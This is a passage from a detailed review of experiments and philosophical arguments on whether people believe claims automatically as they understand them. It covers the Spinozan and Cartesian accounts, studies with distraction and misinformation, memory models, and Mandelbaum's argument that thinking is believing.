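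Almost all of the extra influence came from the aggravating falsehoods. With excusing falsehoods, the busy and undistracted groups were only 0.2 years apart. The Spinozan account predicts that busy people will fail to reject excuses as well as accusations, so it doesn't explain why distraction made so little difference with excuses.

The prison terms that undistracted participants recommended also differed by a year between the two reports, even though these participants had nothing to do but read and knew which statements were false. Pantazi and colleagues point out that many of the analyses in these early papers did not test whether undistracted people were biased too.

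The second experiment again gave participants false information about a criminal defendant under cognitive load, but this time the damage to memory was less selective. According to Pantazi and colleagues, busy participants more often misremembered false sentences as true (the Spinozan error), but they also more often mistook sentences they had read, both true and false, for new ones. Load therefore seems to have made their memory worse in general, as well as increasing Spinozan errors.

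In the third experiment, the false information was about a college student, and participants said how much they liked the student. The experimenters put some participants under time pressure instead of giving them a second task, and the false information swayed them too. This is useful evidence because searching for digits might interfere with reading in some other way, while time pressure adds no competing task but still leaves people less opportunity to reject what they have read.

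### The police reports again, in Brussels

Pantazi and colleagues calculated that 12 participants would give them a 95% chance of detecting an effect on prison terms as large as the one the 1993 paper reported. They analysed data from 74 participants in their first experiment.

In this two-voice version, students heard about Dimitri and a second robber, Etienne. Half of them also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir* ("to have") as they listened. The counting continued through both true and false sentences, unlike the 1993 digit search. Students then proposed a prison term and rated each robber on scales such as dangerousness and likelihood of reoffending.

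The students judged a robber more harshly when the false sentences had made his crime worse. Distraction did not increase this effect. The gap between the two robbers was slightly smaller among students who counted verbs, at 0.48 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the judgements were spread), than among those who only listened, at 0.57. The counting was hard enough to make students remember the reports worse in every respect. They more often mixed up true and false sentences in both directions and mistook old sentences for new ones, but they were not especially prone to taking false sentences for true.

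The second experiment came much closer to a direct replication. Students read the text aloud as it scrolled past on a screen, and half of them looked for the digit 5 during the false sentences only. But true sentences were in green instead of the original black, the digits appeared in groups of six, and the memory test asked for the colour of each sentence. This was meant to identify people who say "true" out of politeness or habit.

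The falsehoods again influenced both groups, and more strongly than before. The gap between the robbers was 1.35 standard deviations with the digit search and 1.00 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Distracted students did worse on the memory test overall, but not in the lopsided way the Spinozan account requires.

This failure to replicate isn't decisive. Pantazi and colleagues had to exclude 20 of their 63 participants, for reasons ranging from dyslexia to crashed computers, and the remaining 43 are enough to rule out an effect of the original size but not a moderate one. Students also responded correctly to only 18% of the digit displays, when pressing one of the two keys at random each time would have got about half right. Many must have let displays go by without responding, and people who neglect a task are less distracted by it. The first experiment doesn't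 have this weakness, since students caught about 70% of the verbs, but it was less like the original.

Pantazi and colleagues suggest that language, colours or details of the task could explain why their results differ from those of 1993, or that students who grew up with video games may be better at doing two things at once. The last idea is hard to reconcile with their finding that distraction made memory worse. They also cite a 1996 study by Fiedler and colleagues, who showed people the inside of a flat and then gave them true and false statements about it. People later "remembered" seeing things that only the false statements had mentioned, whether or not they had been distracted. But nobody had labelled those statements as false, so participants had to rely on their memory of the flat to reject them.

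A third experiment, with no distraction and as many false sentences as true ones, gave a smaller gap of 0.42 standard deviations. In the fourth, students read a short summary of each robbery and then saw additional sentences one at a time, each with "true" or "false" printed below it. Each sentence was labeled true for half of the students and false for the other half. The bias in memory disappeared; overall, students mistook false sentences for true ones no more often than the reverse.

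That fits the Texas results, because the students who learned invented words also saw separate sentences with separate labels. Without the tone, they mistook false for true (21%) about as often as true for false (22%). People seem to show no particular bias when they can give their full attention to one claim and one label, but the bias appears even without distraction when the false claims are part of a story. Pantazi and colleagues think that either a list makes it easier to store each sentence with its label, or sentences in a story gain credibility from fitting together. Their fourth experiment can't separate these explanations. It also swapped labels between sentences, so the change from story to list was not the only difference.

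Their results confirm that people give falsehoods too much weight, but they are a problem for the Spinozan account. If distraction makes no difference, it provides no evidence of the second, effortful step it was supposed to reveal. Pantazi and colleagues conclude that the error probably occurs later, after people have understood and stored a sentence, when they either forget its label or remember the label and fail to use it. A defender could answer that people often fail to reject a claim even when they aren't distracted, but would then have to explain why distraction doesn't make them fail more often.

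Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023) looked for the extra step more directly. In *Evidence for Spinozan “Unbelieving” in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*, they compared the two accounts using brain scans and a "shell game" task and, as the title indicates, concluded in favor of Spinoza's.

### Professional judges

Judges have more practice than student volunteers in disregarding evidence, because their work requires it, and they know that a higher court may review their decisions. In 2020, Pantazi and colleagues therefore tested whether accountability or professional experience would protect people from the false sentences. They used the spoken reports, without any distraction.

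The first experiment divided 71 students into three groups. One group learned before listening that they would have to justify their judgements on video, one learned this after listening, and one was never told. All three groups judged the robber with the aggravating falsehoods more harshly, by an average of 0.94 points on ten-point scales, and expecting to justify their judgements did not change this. Students who knew about the video beforehand were also worse at telling true sentences from false ones than students who were never told, perhaps because worrying about the interview used up some of their attention.

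Then 42 professional judges from a European capital, who had nearly ten years' experience on average, did the task. They were more lenient than the students towards both robbers, but the false sentences influenced them about as much. They misremembered 25% of the false sentences as true and only 5% of the true sentences as false. More experienced judges did no better than less experienced ones.

The most striking result is in the prison terms judges proposed, which averaged 2.3 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 1.18 years when they made it seem less serious. But these averages leave out 13 responses that Pantazi and colleagues classed as outliers, all of them prison terms for the robber whose crime was made to seem less serious. Since 41 judges gave usable judgements, nearly a third of the terms for that robber are missing. A prison term can't be less than zero,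 and the remaining terms were short, so most of the missing ones were probably long, and including them would bring the two averages closer together. The paper's estimate that judges would give the longer prison term after aggravating falsehoods 83% of the time depends on the same trimmed figures.

The evidence from the judges' memory doesn't have this problem, so it is harder to dismiss, and it fits what the students did in Brussels. But the judges were volunteers, 30% of those invited, and they heard each report once, with no file to consult and no colleagues to discuss it with. A judge in a real case could check which statements were false.

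## Experiments that separate remembering from guessing

Someone who calls a false sentence true on a memory test may have come to believe it, or may have forgotten that it was labelled false and guessed. Because the answer is the same either way, later researchers tried to separate the two by changing the claims, the answer options and their analysis.

### Claims that are informative when false

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that it matters whether learning that a statement is false tells people anything useful. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells a student almost nothing, because a twyrin could still be anything else, but learning that George doesn't own a television tells us something about George. People can remember him as unusual, or as the bookish type, and don't need to store "George owns a television" with a note that it is false.

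The researchers first asked 18 people to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they would learn about an unknown 30-year-old if various statements were true or false. Statements like "this person walks barefoot to work" averaged 5.5 if true and 0.8 if false. Statements like "this person owns a television" averaged 1.0 if true and 4.8 if false. Some statements were informative either way ("this person is a liberal"), and others gave little information either way ("this person drinks tea for breakfast").

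Twenty Princeton students then saw 48 such statements, each under a photograph of a face and marked as true or false of that person. A high or low tone sounded after half of the statements, and the student had to press the matching key. Later the students saw the faces and statements again and answered "true" or "false". For statements that are uninformative when false, the tone made students call more false statements true but did not affect their answers about true ones, as in Texas. For statements that are informative when false, the tone did not affect how well students remembered the falsehoods. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two kinds of statement about 5 times in 1,000.

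A Spinozan could reply that the account allows some claims to be easier to reject than others. The tone came only after the students had looked at the statement for four seconds. Someone who learned that George has no television might have accepted the claim and then easily rejected it before the tone sounded. So the result narrows the range of claims for which interruption matters, but it doesn't show that the students never accepted the others.

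The second experiment by Hasson and colleagues tested whether people accept a statement before they know if it is true. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best". Immediately after each one, a string of letters appeared for a quarter of a second, and the student had to decide whether it was an English word. People do this faster when they have just read something that brings the word to mind. On half of the trials the statement was unlabelled, meaning that the students learned whether it was true only after they had decided about the word. If understanding a statement includes accepting it, a word such as "optimist" should come to mind as easily after an unlabelled statement as after a true one. Students took 626 milliseconds to recognise such words after true statements, 698 after unlabelled ones and 721 after false ones.

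This is better evidence against the Spinozan account than the first experiment, because the prediction doesn't involve a second, effortful step. But it fits poorly with the explanation of the first experiment. If people represent an informative falsehood by what it implies, learning that the statement is false should bring "pessimist" to mind, and it didn't measurably do so. Hasson and colleagues suggest that people form a general impression of the person without yet drawing the specific conclusion.

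### Claims that are hard to believe

In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the invented-vocabulary experiment with real-world claims of high or low plausibility. They preregistered it, recording their plan before collecting the data. According to Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, each claim came with a "true" label, a "false" label or none, and participants had to memorise a random sequence of five digits while they took in the label.

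On the Spinozan account, people accept a claim before they assess it, so plausibility can't affect the first step. Busy participants should therefore treat implausible claims as true too, but they didn't. People correctly identified more "true" labels than "false" ones when claims were plausible, and more "false" labels than "true" ones when claims were implausible, though the second difference was smaller. *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, a conference poster by Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), describes the same reversal in people's mistakes. They more often mistook false claims for true when the claims were plausible, and true claims for false when they were implausible.

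Vorms and colleagues conclude that people seem to encode implausible statements as false from the start. They also conclude that the explanations that would save the Spinozan account can be ruled out. But plausibility could also affect people's answers much later, during the memory test. Suppose someone learns that in France you can marry a dead person, which is true, and then forgets that the statement was labeled true. On the test they will probably say "false", whatever they thought when they first read it. Vorms and colleagues expected plausibility to guide people's answers when memory failed. If it does, the 1990 results may also come from the test, and the experiment doesn't show what people believed when they first understood a statement.

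### An "unsure" button

One way to find out whether people are guessing is to let them say they are unsure. Street and Kingstone (2016) did this in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, using a version of the smiling-faces study. They showed 82 Canadian students silent eight-second clips of people talking about someone they had supposedly met on holiday. The word "Truth" or "Lie" followed each clip, and on some trials a tone interrupted the student three-quarters of a second later. The students then saw a still picture of each speaker and had to remember which word had followed. Half the students could answer only "truth" or "lie", while the other half could also say they were unsure.

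In the group with two options, "truth" made up 47% of the answers about uninterrupted clips and 56% of those about interrupted ones. In the group that could also say "unsure", the figures were 48% and 51%, a difference that chance could easily produce. These percentages leave out the "unsure" answers, which were about a tenth of the total. Street and Richardson had earlier found something similar without a second task, by having people give a verdict from the moment a speaker appeared and keep updating it. The verdicts leaned towards "true" at first, but not when people could say that they were unsure.

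Street and Kingstone explain both results with what they call an informed Cartesian account. Interruption leaves people undecided, and when they have to answer, they guess "true" or "false" based on what they expect in that setting, as in Street's theory of lie detection.

The extra "true" answers evidently came from people who would rather have said they were unsure. Guessing would produce this pattern, but so might a weak belief, if people chose the cautious answer when they could. The button alone therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. It is most relevant to the study with faces, which allowed two answers, while the study with invented words allowed four.

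### A model of remembering and guessing

Researchers at the University of Mannheim, led by Lena Nadarevic, instead let people guess and estimated how much of each score came from guessing. They used a multinomial model, which treats each answer on a memory test as the end of a chain of steps and gives each step a probability. For a claim that participants saw labeled "false", the steps are as follows.

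1. The participant recognises the claim with probability D.
2. If so, the participant also remembers the label with probability d, and answers "false".
3. A participant who recognises the claim but has forgotten the label guesses "true" with probability a, and otherwise "false".
4. A participant who doesn't recognise the claim guesses that it is old with probability b, and otherwise answers "new".
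5. After guessing that it is old, the participant guesses "true" with probability g, and otherwise "false".

The full model also allows people to guess that a claim had no label. Leaving that out, the chance that someone calls a false claim true is

D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg

and the chance that someone calls a true claim false is

D(1 − d)(1 − a) + (1 − D)b(1 − g)

Suppose D is 0.6, d is 0.4 and b is 0.3, and memory is equally good for both labels. When people guess, they say "true" 70% of the time, whether or not they recognise the claim. Out of 1,000 false claims, people recognise 600 and remember the label of 240. They guess about the other 360 and call 252 of them true. They don't recognise the remaining 400, but guess that 120 of these are old and call 84 of those true. They therefore call 336 false claims true, or about 34%. Out of 1,000 true claims, the same steps show that people call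 108 + 36 = 144 false, or about 14%.

The table compares the example with the answers that the interrupted students of Gilbert and colleagues gave.

| Claims | Answered "true" | Answered "false" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, in the example | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| False, interrupted students | 33% | 35% | 32% |
| True, in the example | 58% | 14% | 28% |
| True, interrupted students | 58% | 17% | 25% |

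So guessing could have produced the 1990 pattern even if people remembered "true" and "false" labels equally well. The example doesn't show that it did, because its values were chosen to fit the pattern. Other values would fit as well, including some where people remember "false" labels less often.

The example is also inaccurate because all of its "other" answers are "new". The interrupted students called only 9% of the sentences new and more often said that they had seen no label. To correct this, we can set D to 0.87 and d to 0.25, and assume that people who have to guess a label choose "true" 48% of the time, "false" 24% and "no information" 28%. The two error rates are then 33% and 17%, as in 1990.

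A harder problem for the guessing explanation is that the students did not lean towards "true" when nothing interrupted them. Guessing can explain the whole experiment only if the tone made students forget labels and also made them guess "true" more often once they had forgotten. Later experiments with the model gave some evidence for the second effect.

Gilbert and colleagues argued against guessing by noting that the students tended to call new sentences false. This tendency is evidence about g but not direct evidence about a, which accounts for 252 of the 336 mistakes in the example. If g falls to 0.27, which matches the students' answers about new sentences, people still call 28% of false claims true and only 20% of true claims false.

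### What people remember once guessing is removed

In *Spinoza's error*, Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) gave participants trivia statements from three speakers. Hans's statements were all true, Paul's were all false, and half of Fritz's were true. Participants who knew this in advance were better at remembering which statements came from Hans and Paul than those who knew only the names, and they did equally well for both speakers. They did much worse for Fritz, whose name didn't indicate whether a statement was true. This suggests that participants had stored the label "true" as well as "false", as the Cartesian account predicts.

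That experiment included no distraction, so the two researchers added one in their later comparison of trivia with nonsense words. In one version, 65 students imagined they were preparing for a quiz show and learned trivia labelled "true", "false" or "uncertain". Half of them also had to respond to pictures of their mother or little brother that kept interrupting the task. The interruptions worsened their memory for both "true" and "false" labels.

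In another version, 86 students imagined a journey through Suriname and learned invented words, with telephone calls as the interruption. A simple count of correct answers resembled the 1990 result, because interrupted students got fewer false sentences right and just as many true ones. But by the model's estimates, interrupted students had worse memory only for "true" labels and guessed "true" more often. The increase in "true" guesses also appeared with trivia, and guessing can explain the Texas experiment only if interruption has this effect.

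The version with invented words is less conclusive than this suggests. In the simple count, the interruption affected memory for the three kinds of label ("true", "false" and "uncertain") slightly differently, but chance alone would produce differences as large about 27 times in 100. In the model's estimates, the drop in memory for "true" labels was statistically significant and the change for "false" labels was not, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two. If the result is sound, it may be because only the correct translations were worth learning.

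Another possibility is that people mentally label the claims that surprise them, which would be the false ones when most claims are true and the true ones when most are false. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, tested this with 208 German speakers, using claims about invented products such as Gaton jam, which "consists of fruits cooked directly without additives". Participants imagined that a consumer protection institute had tested the claims. A green thumbs-up badge marked a claim as true, a red thumbs-down badge marked it as false, and unchecked claims had no badge. Each person saw 60 claims, 12 of them without a badge. One group saw 36 green badges and 12 red ones, and the other saw the reverse.

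Ford and Nadarevic instead varied the plausibility of individual claims. Their 328 American participants read statements about laws, customs and countries. Some were plausible, such as the false claim that Dubai has the most skyscrapers of any city, and others were implausible, such as the false claim that flushing the toilet at night is illegal in Switzerland. The table shows the model's estimates from both experiments. The last column shows how often people guessed "true" when they recognised a claim but didn't remember its label.

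| Experiment and claims | Memory for "true" labels | Memory for "false" labels | Guessed "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadarevic and Bell, mostly true | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Nadarevic and Bell, mostly false | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Ford and Nadarevic, plausible | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Ford and Nadarevic, implausible | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

With the advertising claims, memory for the two labels did not differ significantly in either group. Nadarevic and Bell had planned the study to have a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15, so it could have missed a gap of a few points. But people who had forgotten the label guessed "true" two-thirds of the time when most claims were true, and about a quarter of the time when most were false.

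Plausibility also changed how people guessed, and this time it affected their memory too. People remembered "true" labels on implausible claims, such as that you can marry a dead person in France, better than "false" ones, presumably because the "true" labels were surprising. For plausible claims, the label made hardly any difference. In the advertising experiment, surprise helped people recognise the claim but did not improve their memory of the label. Ford and Nadarevic suggest that a rare badge makes its claim stand out, whereas plausibility leads people to expect a particular label on each claim.

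Ford and Nadarevic also tried to replicate the plausibility effect that Vorms and colleagues had reported, and the result depended on the measure. Their preregistered measure was the share of labels people got right among the claims they had correctly recognised. On this measure, plausibility made no significant difference to how often people got true and false labels right (chance would produce a difference that large 13.5 times in 100). The effect did appear on the measure that Vorms and colleagues had used, which counts correct labels among all the claims shown, and chance would produce it only 5 times in 1,000. But this measure also counts a label as wrong when someone fails to recognise the claim, and people recognised claims somewhat better when the label agreed with their expectations.

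Ford and Nadarevic call this a successful replication, but it would be safer to say that the effect is small and much of it comes from recognition and guessing. Even on the second measure, only plausible claims showed a significant difference between true and false labels. Ford and Nadarevic also left out the digits to make the setting more natural, so their experiment can't show what distraction does to implausible claims. Their implausible claims were not very far-fetched either. People in an earlier test rated them 4.1 out of 10 for plausibility, compared with 7.1 for the plausible ones.

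The two experiments also give some support to the old check with unseen sentences. People guessed similarly about claims they recognised and claims they didn't. In the advertising experiment, for example, a was 0.66 and g was 0.73 in one group, and 0.26 and 0.28 in the other. If the Texas students did the same, their lean towards "false" on new sentences is a reason to doubt that they leaned strongly towards "true" on the ones they recognised.

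### Whether label memory can test the Spinozan account

Nadarevic and Bell conclude that their results count against the Spinozan account. They argue that if the mind tagged only falsehoods, it would store nothing extra for a claim with a green "true" badge. In memory, that claim would be no different from one with no badge, so people should remember "true" labels less well than "false" ones, but they don't.

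The prediction follows for the librarian who tags only fiction, but it holds for people only if the tag is the only trace a label leaves. The experimenters had told participants to memorise the green thumbs-up they saw on a screen. A person can remember seeing a thumbs-up as they would remember seeing a red car, separately from any belief about jam. A Spinozan can therefore say that people accept the claim about Gaton jam as soon as they understand it, and then also remember the thumbs-up.

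The evidence against the strict library version is good. The model's estimates imply that people in the mostly true group called 47% of the claims with green badges true, but only 21% of the claims without a badge. In the mostly false group, the figures were 41% and 9%. People could clearly tell claims that had passed the test from claims that nobody had tested. But if a Spinozan account allows that people remember both badges and beliefs, it doesn't have to predict better memory for one kind of label than the other, so equal memory for them isn't evidence against it.

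This defence also weakens the evidence from Gilbert and colleagues' first two studies. They inferred what people believed from what they remembered about labels, so if label memory doesn't measure belief, those studies lose most of their force too. Street and Kingstone make a similar point about the objection that people who press "unsure" may still believe the claim unconsciously. They say that anyone who dismisses their data for that reason must also dismiss the evidence for the Spinozan account, which comes from the same kind of button press.

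A second difficulty is that the model has no step for someone who sincerely remembers a false claim as true, so it treats every "true" answer to a false claim as a guess. Suppose the Spinozan account is right and an interrupted student did not get as far as rejecting a false sentence. Asked about it later, the student would say "true" with conviction, but the model would count the answer as a guess. The increase in "true" guesses among interrupted students could therefore be the acceptance that Gilbert and colleagues were looking for.

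People's guesses changed with the setting, which makes this less likely. When most of the advertising claims were false, people who had forgotten the label guessed "true" only 26% of the time, and the figure for implausible claims was 29%. If these guesses came from people accepting claims and never rejecting them, they should have leaned towards "true" in every setting. A defender of the Spinozan account could still say that people who expected falsehoods had the time and attention to reject the claims, since neither experiment distracted anyone. Interrupting people in a setting where most claims are false would test this. The Spinozan account predicts that the interruption would push their answers towards "true", while the informed Cartesian account predicts that they would keep guessing "false".

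Experiments can also measure belief by something other than labels, such as the prison terms in the police-report experiments. Defenders of the Spinozan account, including in the philosophical paper *Belief*, emphasize evidence that people use claims they accepted while distracted as premises in further reasoning. *Illusory implications* (2025) proposes asking people about new statements that follow from or conflict with one they have seen. If reading a claim makes a conflicting statement seem less true, familiarity is an unlikely explanation, because repetition normally makes things seem truer.

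## Whether readers check claims automatically, and whether understanding is believing

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) argue in *You don't have to believe everything you read* that people quickly, and without deciding to, compare what they read with what they already know as a normal part of understanding it. For example, a reader can tell that "Soft soap is edible" is false without red type to mark it. Nobody can check "A twyrin is a doctor" this way, because nobody knows anything about twyrins.

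### A spelling task

To test this, the researchers gave 32 psychology students a task in which truth didn't matter. Three-word sentences appeared on a screen one word at a time, with 750 milliseconds per word. When a tone sounded, the student judged whether the current word was spelled correctly. On the trials that counted, the tone always came with the last word. Half of the sentences in these trials were obviously true and half obviously false, and half of each kind ended in a misspelled word. In a second experiment, 37 students did the same task with the words appearing faster, every 300 or 600 milliseconds. The table shows average response times in milliseconds.

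| Experiment | Sentence | "Yes" (spelled correctly) | "No" (misspelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | True | 744 | 682 |
| First | False | 893 | 729 |
| Second | True | 697 | 758 |
| Second | False | 912 | 790 |

In the first experiment, false sentences delayed students' "yes" answers by 149 milliseconds and their "no" answers by only 46. Surprise alone can't explain the difference, because it should delay both answers equally. In the second, students answered "no" faster than "yes" after false sentences and "yes" faster than "no" after true ones. Students seem to have already reacted to a false sentence with a "no", which interfered with answering "yes" about the spelling. Richter and colleagues call this the epistemic Stroop effect, after the task in which people struggle to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

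The strength of the association between words didn't account for the delays, even though a word like "perfume" could prepare a reader for "scents". The words in the true and false sentences were also about equally associated in large collections of text.

The checking looks involuntary because nobody asked the students to do it and it made them worse at their task. But the response times don't show whether the students briefly accepted a false sentence before rejecting it, because they took most of a second to answer, which is long enough to do both. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't falsify the Spinozan account and can't settle the order of the steps. The results do count against the idea that rejection is a slow step that readers take only when they have a reason to.

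### Opinions and disputed science

Involuntary checking may extend to opinions. In *That's My Truth*, Gilead, Sela and Maril had people quickly judge whether statements of opinion were grammatical, then rate how much they agreed with them. One statement was that the internet has made people more isolated, and another that it has made them more sociable. People were faster to confirm that a statement was grammatical when they agreed with it. But the ratings came second, so people may instead have agreed more with some statements because they had been easy to read.

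In *More than true or false*, Abendroth and Richter (2026) avoided this problem by asking participants for their opinions first. They used true and false claims on both sides of disputed issues such as biomass fuel and vegan diets for children. One false claim in favour of biomass was that German biomass could already meet the country's entire demand for fuel. In one experiment, 84 people read 56 claims word by word and said whether the last word was blue ("yes") or black ("no"). They took 50 milliseconds longer to say "yes" after false claims than after true ones, and 26 milliseconds longer after claims that clashed with their opinions than after claims that fitted them.

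The 26-millisecond delay is weak evidence. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and the result would not reach the usual cutoff for significance on a two-sided test. A bigger problem is that clashing claims delayed "no" answers by about 56 milliseconds, more than twice as much as "yes" answers. If readers were reacting to these claims with an inner "no", the delay should have been mainly on "yes" answers. It looks more as if clashing claims slowed people down generally.

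A larger experiment with 226 people and 40 claims found no overall effect of opinion on "yes" answers. But people still took about 45 milliseconds longer to say "yes" after false claims than after true ones, and this time they were no slower to say "no". The next table gives the delay for "yes" answers in milliseconds.

| Participants | Claims that fit their opinion | Claims that clash with it | No opinion either way |
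|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 8 | 63 | 77 |
| 226 | 25 | 74 | 36 |

In both experiments, falsehood caused a clear delay when the claim clashed with the reader's opinion but not when it fitted. Abendroth and Richter conclude that people may involuntarily treat a claim as true when it fits their opinion. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence that opinion changes the delay was close to the cutoff for statistical significance in both experiments. Opinion had a much clearer effect on participants' explicit judgements. In the larger experiment, people called 47% of false claims true when the claims fitted their opinions and 31% when they clashed. These participants had correctly answered about 30 of 40 questions about the relevant facts.

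Any automatic checking that readers do compares a claim with their own beliefs, not with the facts. Someone with mistaken beliefs may therefore hesitate at a true sentence and read a false one without pausing.

### When readers know too little to check

The sentences that counted in the spelling task were all about well-known topics, and another experiment by Richter and colleagues shows why this matters. They repeated the 1990 study of interrupted learning with 36 students, keeping the labels and the tone but replacing the invented words with real claims. The students had firm beliefs about some of the claims ("Perfume contains scents") and hardly any about others ("Toothpaste contains sulfur").

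The interruption lowered the share of correct answers from 55% to 45% for false claims about unfamiliar matters, but only from 83% to 79% for false claims about familiar ones, a drop just short of statistical significance. It made no difference for true claims of either kind. Knowledge therefore protected the students considerably, though perhaps not completely.

The students might have accepted "Soft soap is edible" while distracted and then used what they knew about soap to answer correctly on the test. To test this, the researchers varied how long the students had to answer. Shorter limits hurt accuracy severely for unfamiliar claims and for familiar claims that hadn't appeared in the learning phase, but only moderately for familiar claims that had. The students had apparently checked those claims when they first read them, even while distracted.

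Richter and colleagues think the Spinozan account may well be right about claims that people lack the knowledge to check. Their examples are patients reading medical information and people reading about events they didn't witness. A reader of Dimitri's police report is in this position, since nothing they already know could show whether he held a gun to the clerk's head.

People who don't know a subject can still consider who is speaking. *When does source information help?* (2020) reports that people were more likely to call statements true when a competent source made them, and that the source mattered much more when people were uncertain about the statement. Considering the source helps only if the reader knows something about it.

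Knowing the relevant facts doesn't always protect readers from errors either. Abendroth and Richter describe an experiment by Fazio and colleagues in which people answered simple questions, such as which ocean is the largest, and two weeks later read stories containing plausible errors about the same facts. Some then gave the story's wrong answer to questions they had first answered correctly. Even if readers check claims automatically, they miss some errors, and a story may make this more likely by absorbing their attention.

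### Mandelbaum's argument

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends the strictest form of the Spinozan account. In *Thinking is Believing* (2014), he argues that, because of how the human mind works, people can't understand a claim without immediately believing it. His argument has four main steps.

1. Accepting a claim takes no effort.
2. Rejecting a claim takes effort, and people can do it only after accepting the claim.
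3. Claims that people accept while distracted go on to act as premises in their reasoning and to affect what they do.
4. A mental state that does these things is a belief.

The fourth step relies on a definition of belief as a state that perception can cause, that supplies premises for inferences, and that combines with desires to produce behaviour. Belief also comes in degrees. Mandelbaum claims that understanding a sentence raises a person's confidence in it at least to the level where the belief would generally affect behaviour, given suitable desires.

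For the first two steps he relies mainly on the load experiments, in which distraction damaged memory for falsehoods but not for truths. He adds evidence from personality questionnaires. In a study by Knowles and Condon, people who had to pick out piano notes from background music agreed with more statements about themselves than people who only heard the music. Distraction should have this effect if people agree unless they make a further effort.

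More strikingly, false information can influence people even when they are warned about it in advance. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard had people look at 25 pairs of suicide notes and guess which note in each pair was real. The experimenters told some people they had done very well (24 right, for example) and others they had done badly (7 right), then later revealed that the scores were made up. People still rated their own ability in line with the scores. That might only mean that beliefs are hard to give up once formed. But Wegner and colleagues told people before the task that the feedback would be false, and it still influenced them. Mandelbaum argues that people who could withhold belief would surely have done so here.

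The evidence for the third step is the police-report experiment of 1993, in which false statements affected the prison terms that distracted people proposed. They used the false details to decide on a punishment, as well as misremembering which ones were labeled false.

The obvious objection is that people can consider the sentence "Dogs are made out of paper" and be sure they don't believe it. Mandelbaum replies that people have little direct access to their beliefs. For example, most people asked whether they like pinto beans will work out the answer from what they have ordered in the past. He also separates belief, which can be unconscious, from endorsing a claim, which is a conscious choice. On his view, someone who is sure that dogs aren't made of paper doesn't endorse the claim, but may still have believed it a moment ago.

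This reply protects the theory from objections based on introspection but makes it harder to test. If people's sincere reports don't count as evidence that they lack a belief, researchers have to infer the belief from something else people do.

### Repetition

People rate statements as more likely to be true if they have seen them before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Nicolas Porot and Mandelbaum give it a central place in *Belief*, tracing it to a 1977 paper by Hasher and colleagues. Since then, researchers have found that repetition raises truth ratings for fake news, conspiracy theories and statements people know to be false. In 2022, Lacassagne and colleagues found the effect even with sentences as absurd as "The Earth is a perfect square". Porot and Mandelbaum think the simplest explanation is that mere exposure to a claim causes belief.

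Someone may rate a claim as more likely to be true and still disbelieve it, for example by moving from "certainly false" to "very probably false". In the glark study, reading a false sentence once raised the share of "true" answers by only about 8 percentage points.

Familiarity can explain the effect, as it can in the glark study, even if people don't believe the sentence when they first read it. They would then come to believe it, or rate it somewhat higher, only when asked to judge it.

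The Spinozan account also doesn't explain the effect by itself. People have to read a new statement before they can rate it, so on this account they have already accepted it, just as they accepted the repeated one. To explain why repeated statements get higher ratings, a Spinozan has to add that each exposure strengthens the belief. Mandelbaum's graded beliefs allow for this addition, but the familiarity explanation predicts the same ratings, so the effect doesn't help much in choosing between the two explanations.

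### Objections to the other steps

Peters (2017), in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, challenges the first step by pointing out that the load experiments show only what people do under load. People might stay neutral about a claim when they can pay enough attention and accept it only when they are too distracted, and they would still make the same memory errors. To show that everyone accepts every claim, a Spinozan needs evidence from people who aren't under load.

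The suicide-note study might seem to provide it, but Levy and Mandelbaum attribute that result to a fast task that left participants without the energy to reject the feedback. Peters replies that the study then provides no evidence about people who do have the energy. He adds that participants may have forgotten the warning. They also had little other information to use when they estimated their scores, so a half-remembered number could have influenced them even if they had never believed it.

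Peters's suggestion doesn't explain why an overloaded person should settle on "true" rather than "false" or no answer. The guessing explanations account for this better, because they attribute the tendency towards "true" to what people expect.

Peters uses the spelling task to argue against the second step. People generally make a mental effort to achieve something, and these students had no reason to assess the sentences. Peters therefore finds it more likely that they rejected false ones such as "Soft soap is edible" automatically than that they did so with very little effort, as a Spinozan could say.

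*Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026) also found that, contrary to expectation, distraction didn't make people accept more false headlines. In the experiment, 634 people at Chilean universities judged 32 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. For half of the headlines, they had to hold a five-digit number in memory while judging. This made them forget more of the digits and judge more slowly. The slowing weakens the result somewhat, since people may have taken longer to do the work of rejecting a false headline instead of skipping it. The experiment also took place in late 2023, when most participants would have known a good deal about COVID-19, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar subjects.

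The third and fourth steps have a different problem. Even if readers take "Soft soap is edible" as true for a fraction of a second, this is a belief by Mandelbaum's definition only if it can supply premises and affect behaviour, and it may be gone before it does either. The prison terms aren't evidence that a falsehood people reject at once ever had this role, because they show the influence of falsehoods that people had failed to reject.

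A momentary acceptance may also be too isolated to count as a belief. Bongiorno (2021), in *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions*, explains that many philosophers expect a belief to have some support from evidence, fit with a person's other beliefs, and guide action. If someone says that Paula dislikes wine but then buys three bottles for her dinner party, we doubt that the speaker believes it. A reader's fleeting acceptance that soft soap is edible meets these standards even less well.

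Spinozans answer that people store beliefs in separate fragments, so a person can believe a claim in one fragment and its negation in another. Different situations activate different fragments. Bongiorno gives the example of a law professor who sincerely professes racial equality but looks away when a black passenger boards the bus. Fragmentation makes contradictory beliefs possible, and the second belief could explain why the professor looks away. In the soap example there is no such behaviour to explain, so fragmentation gives no reason to think that the person ever held the belief.

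### Vigilance and a limited capacity to reject

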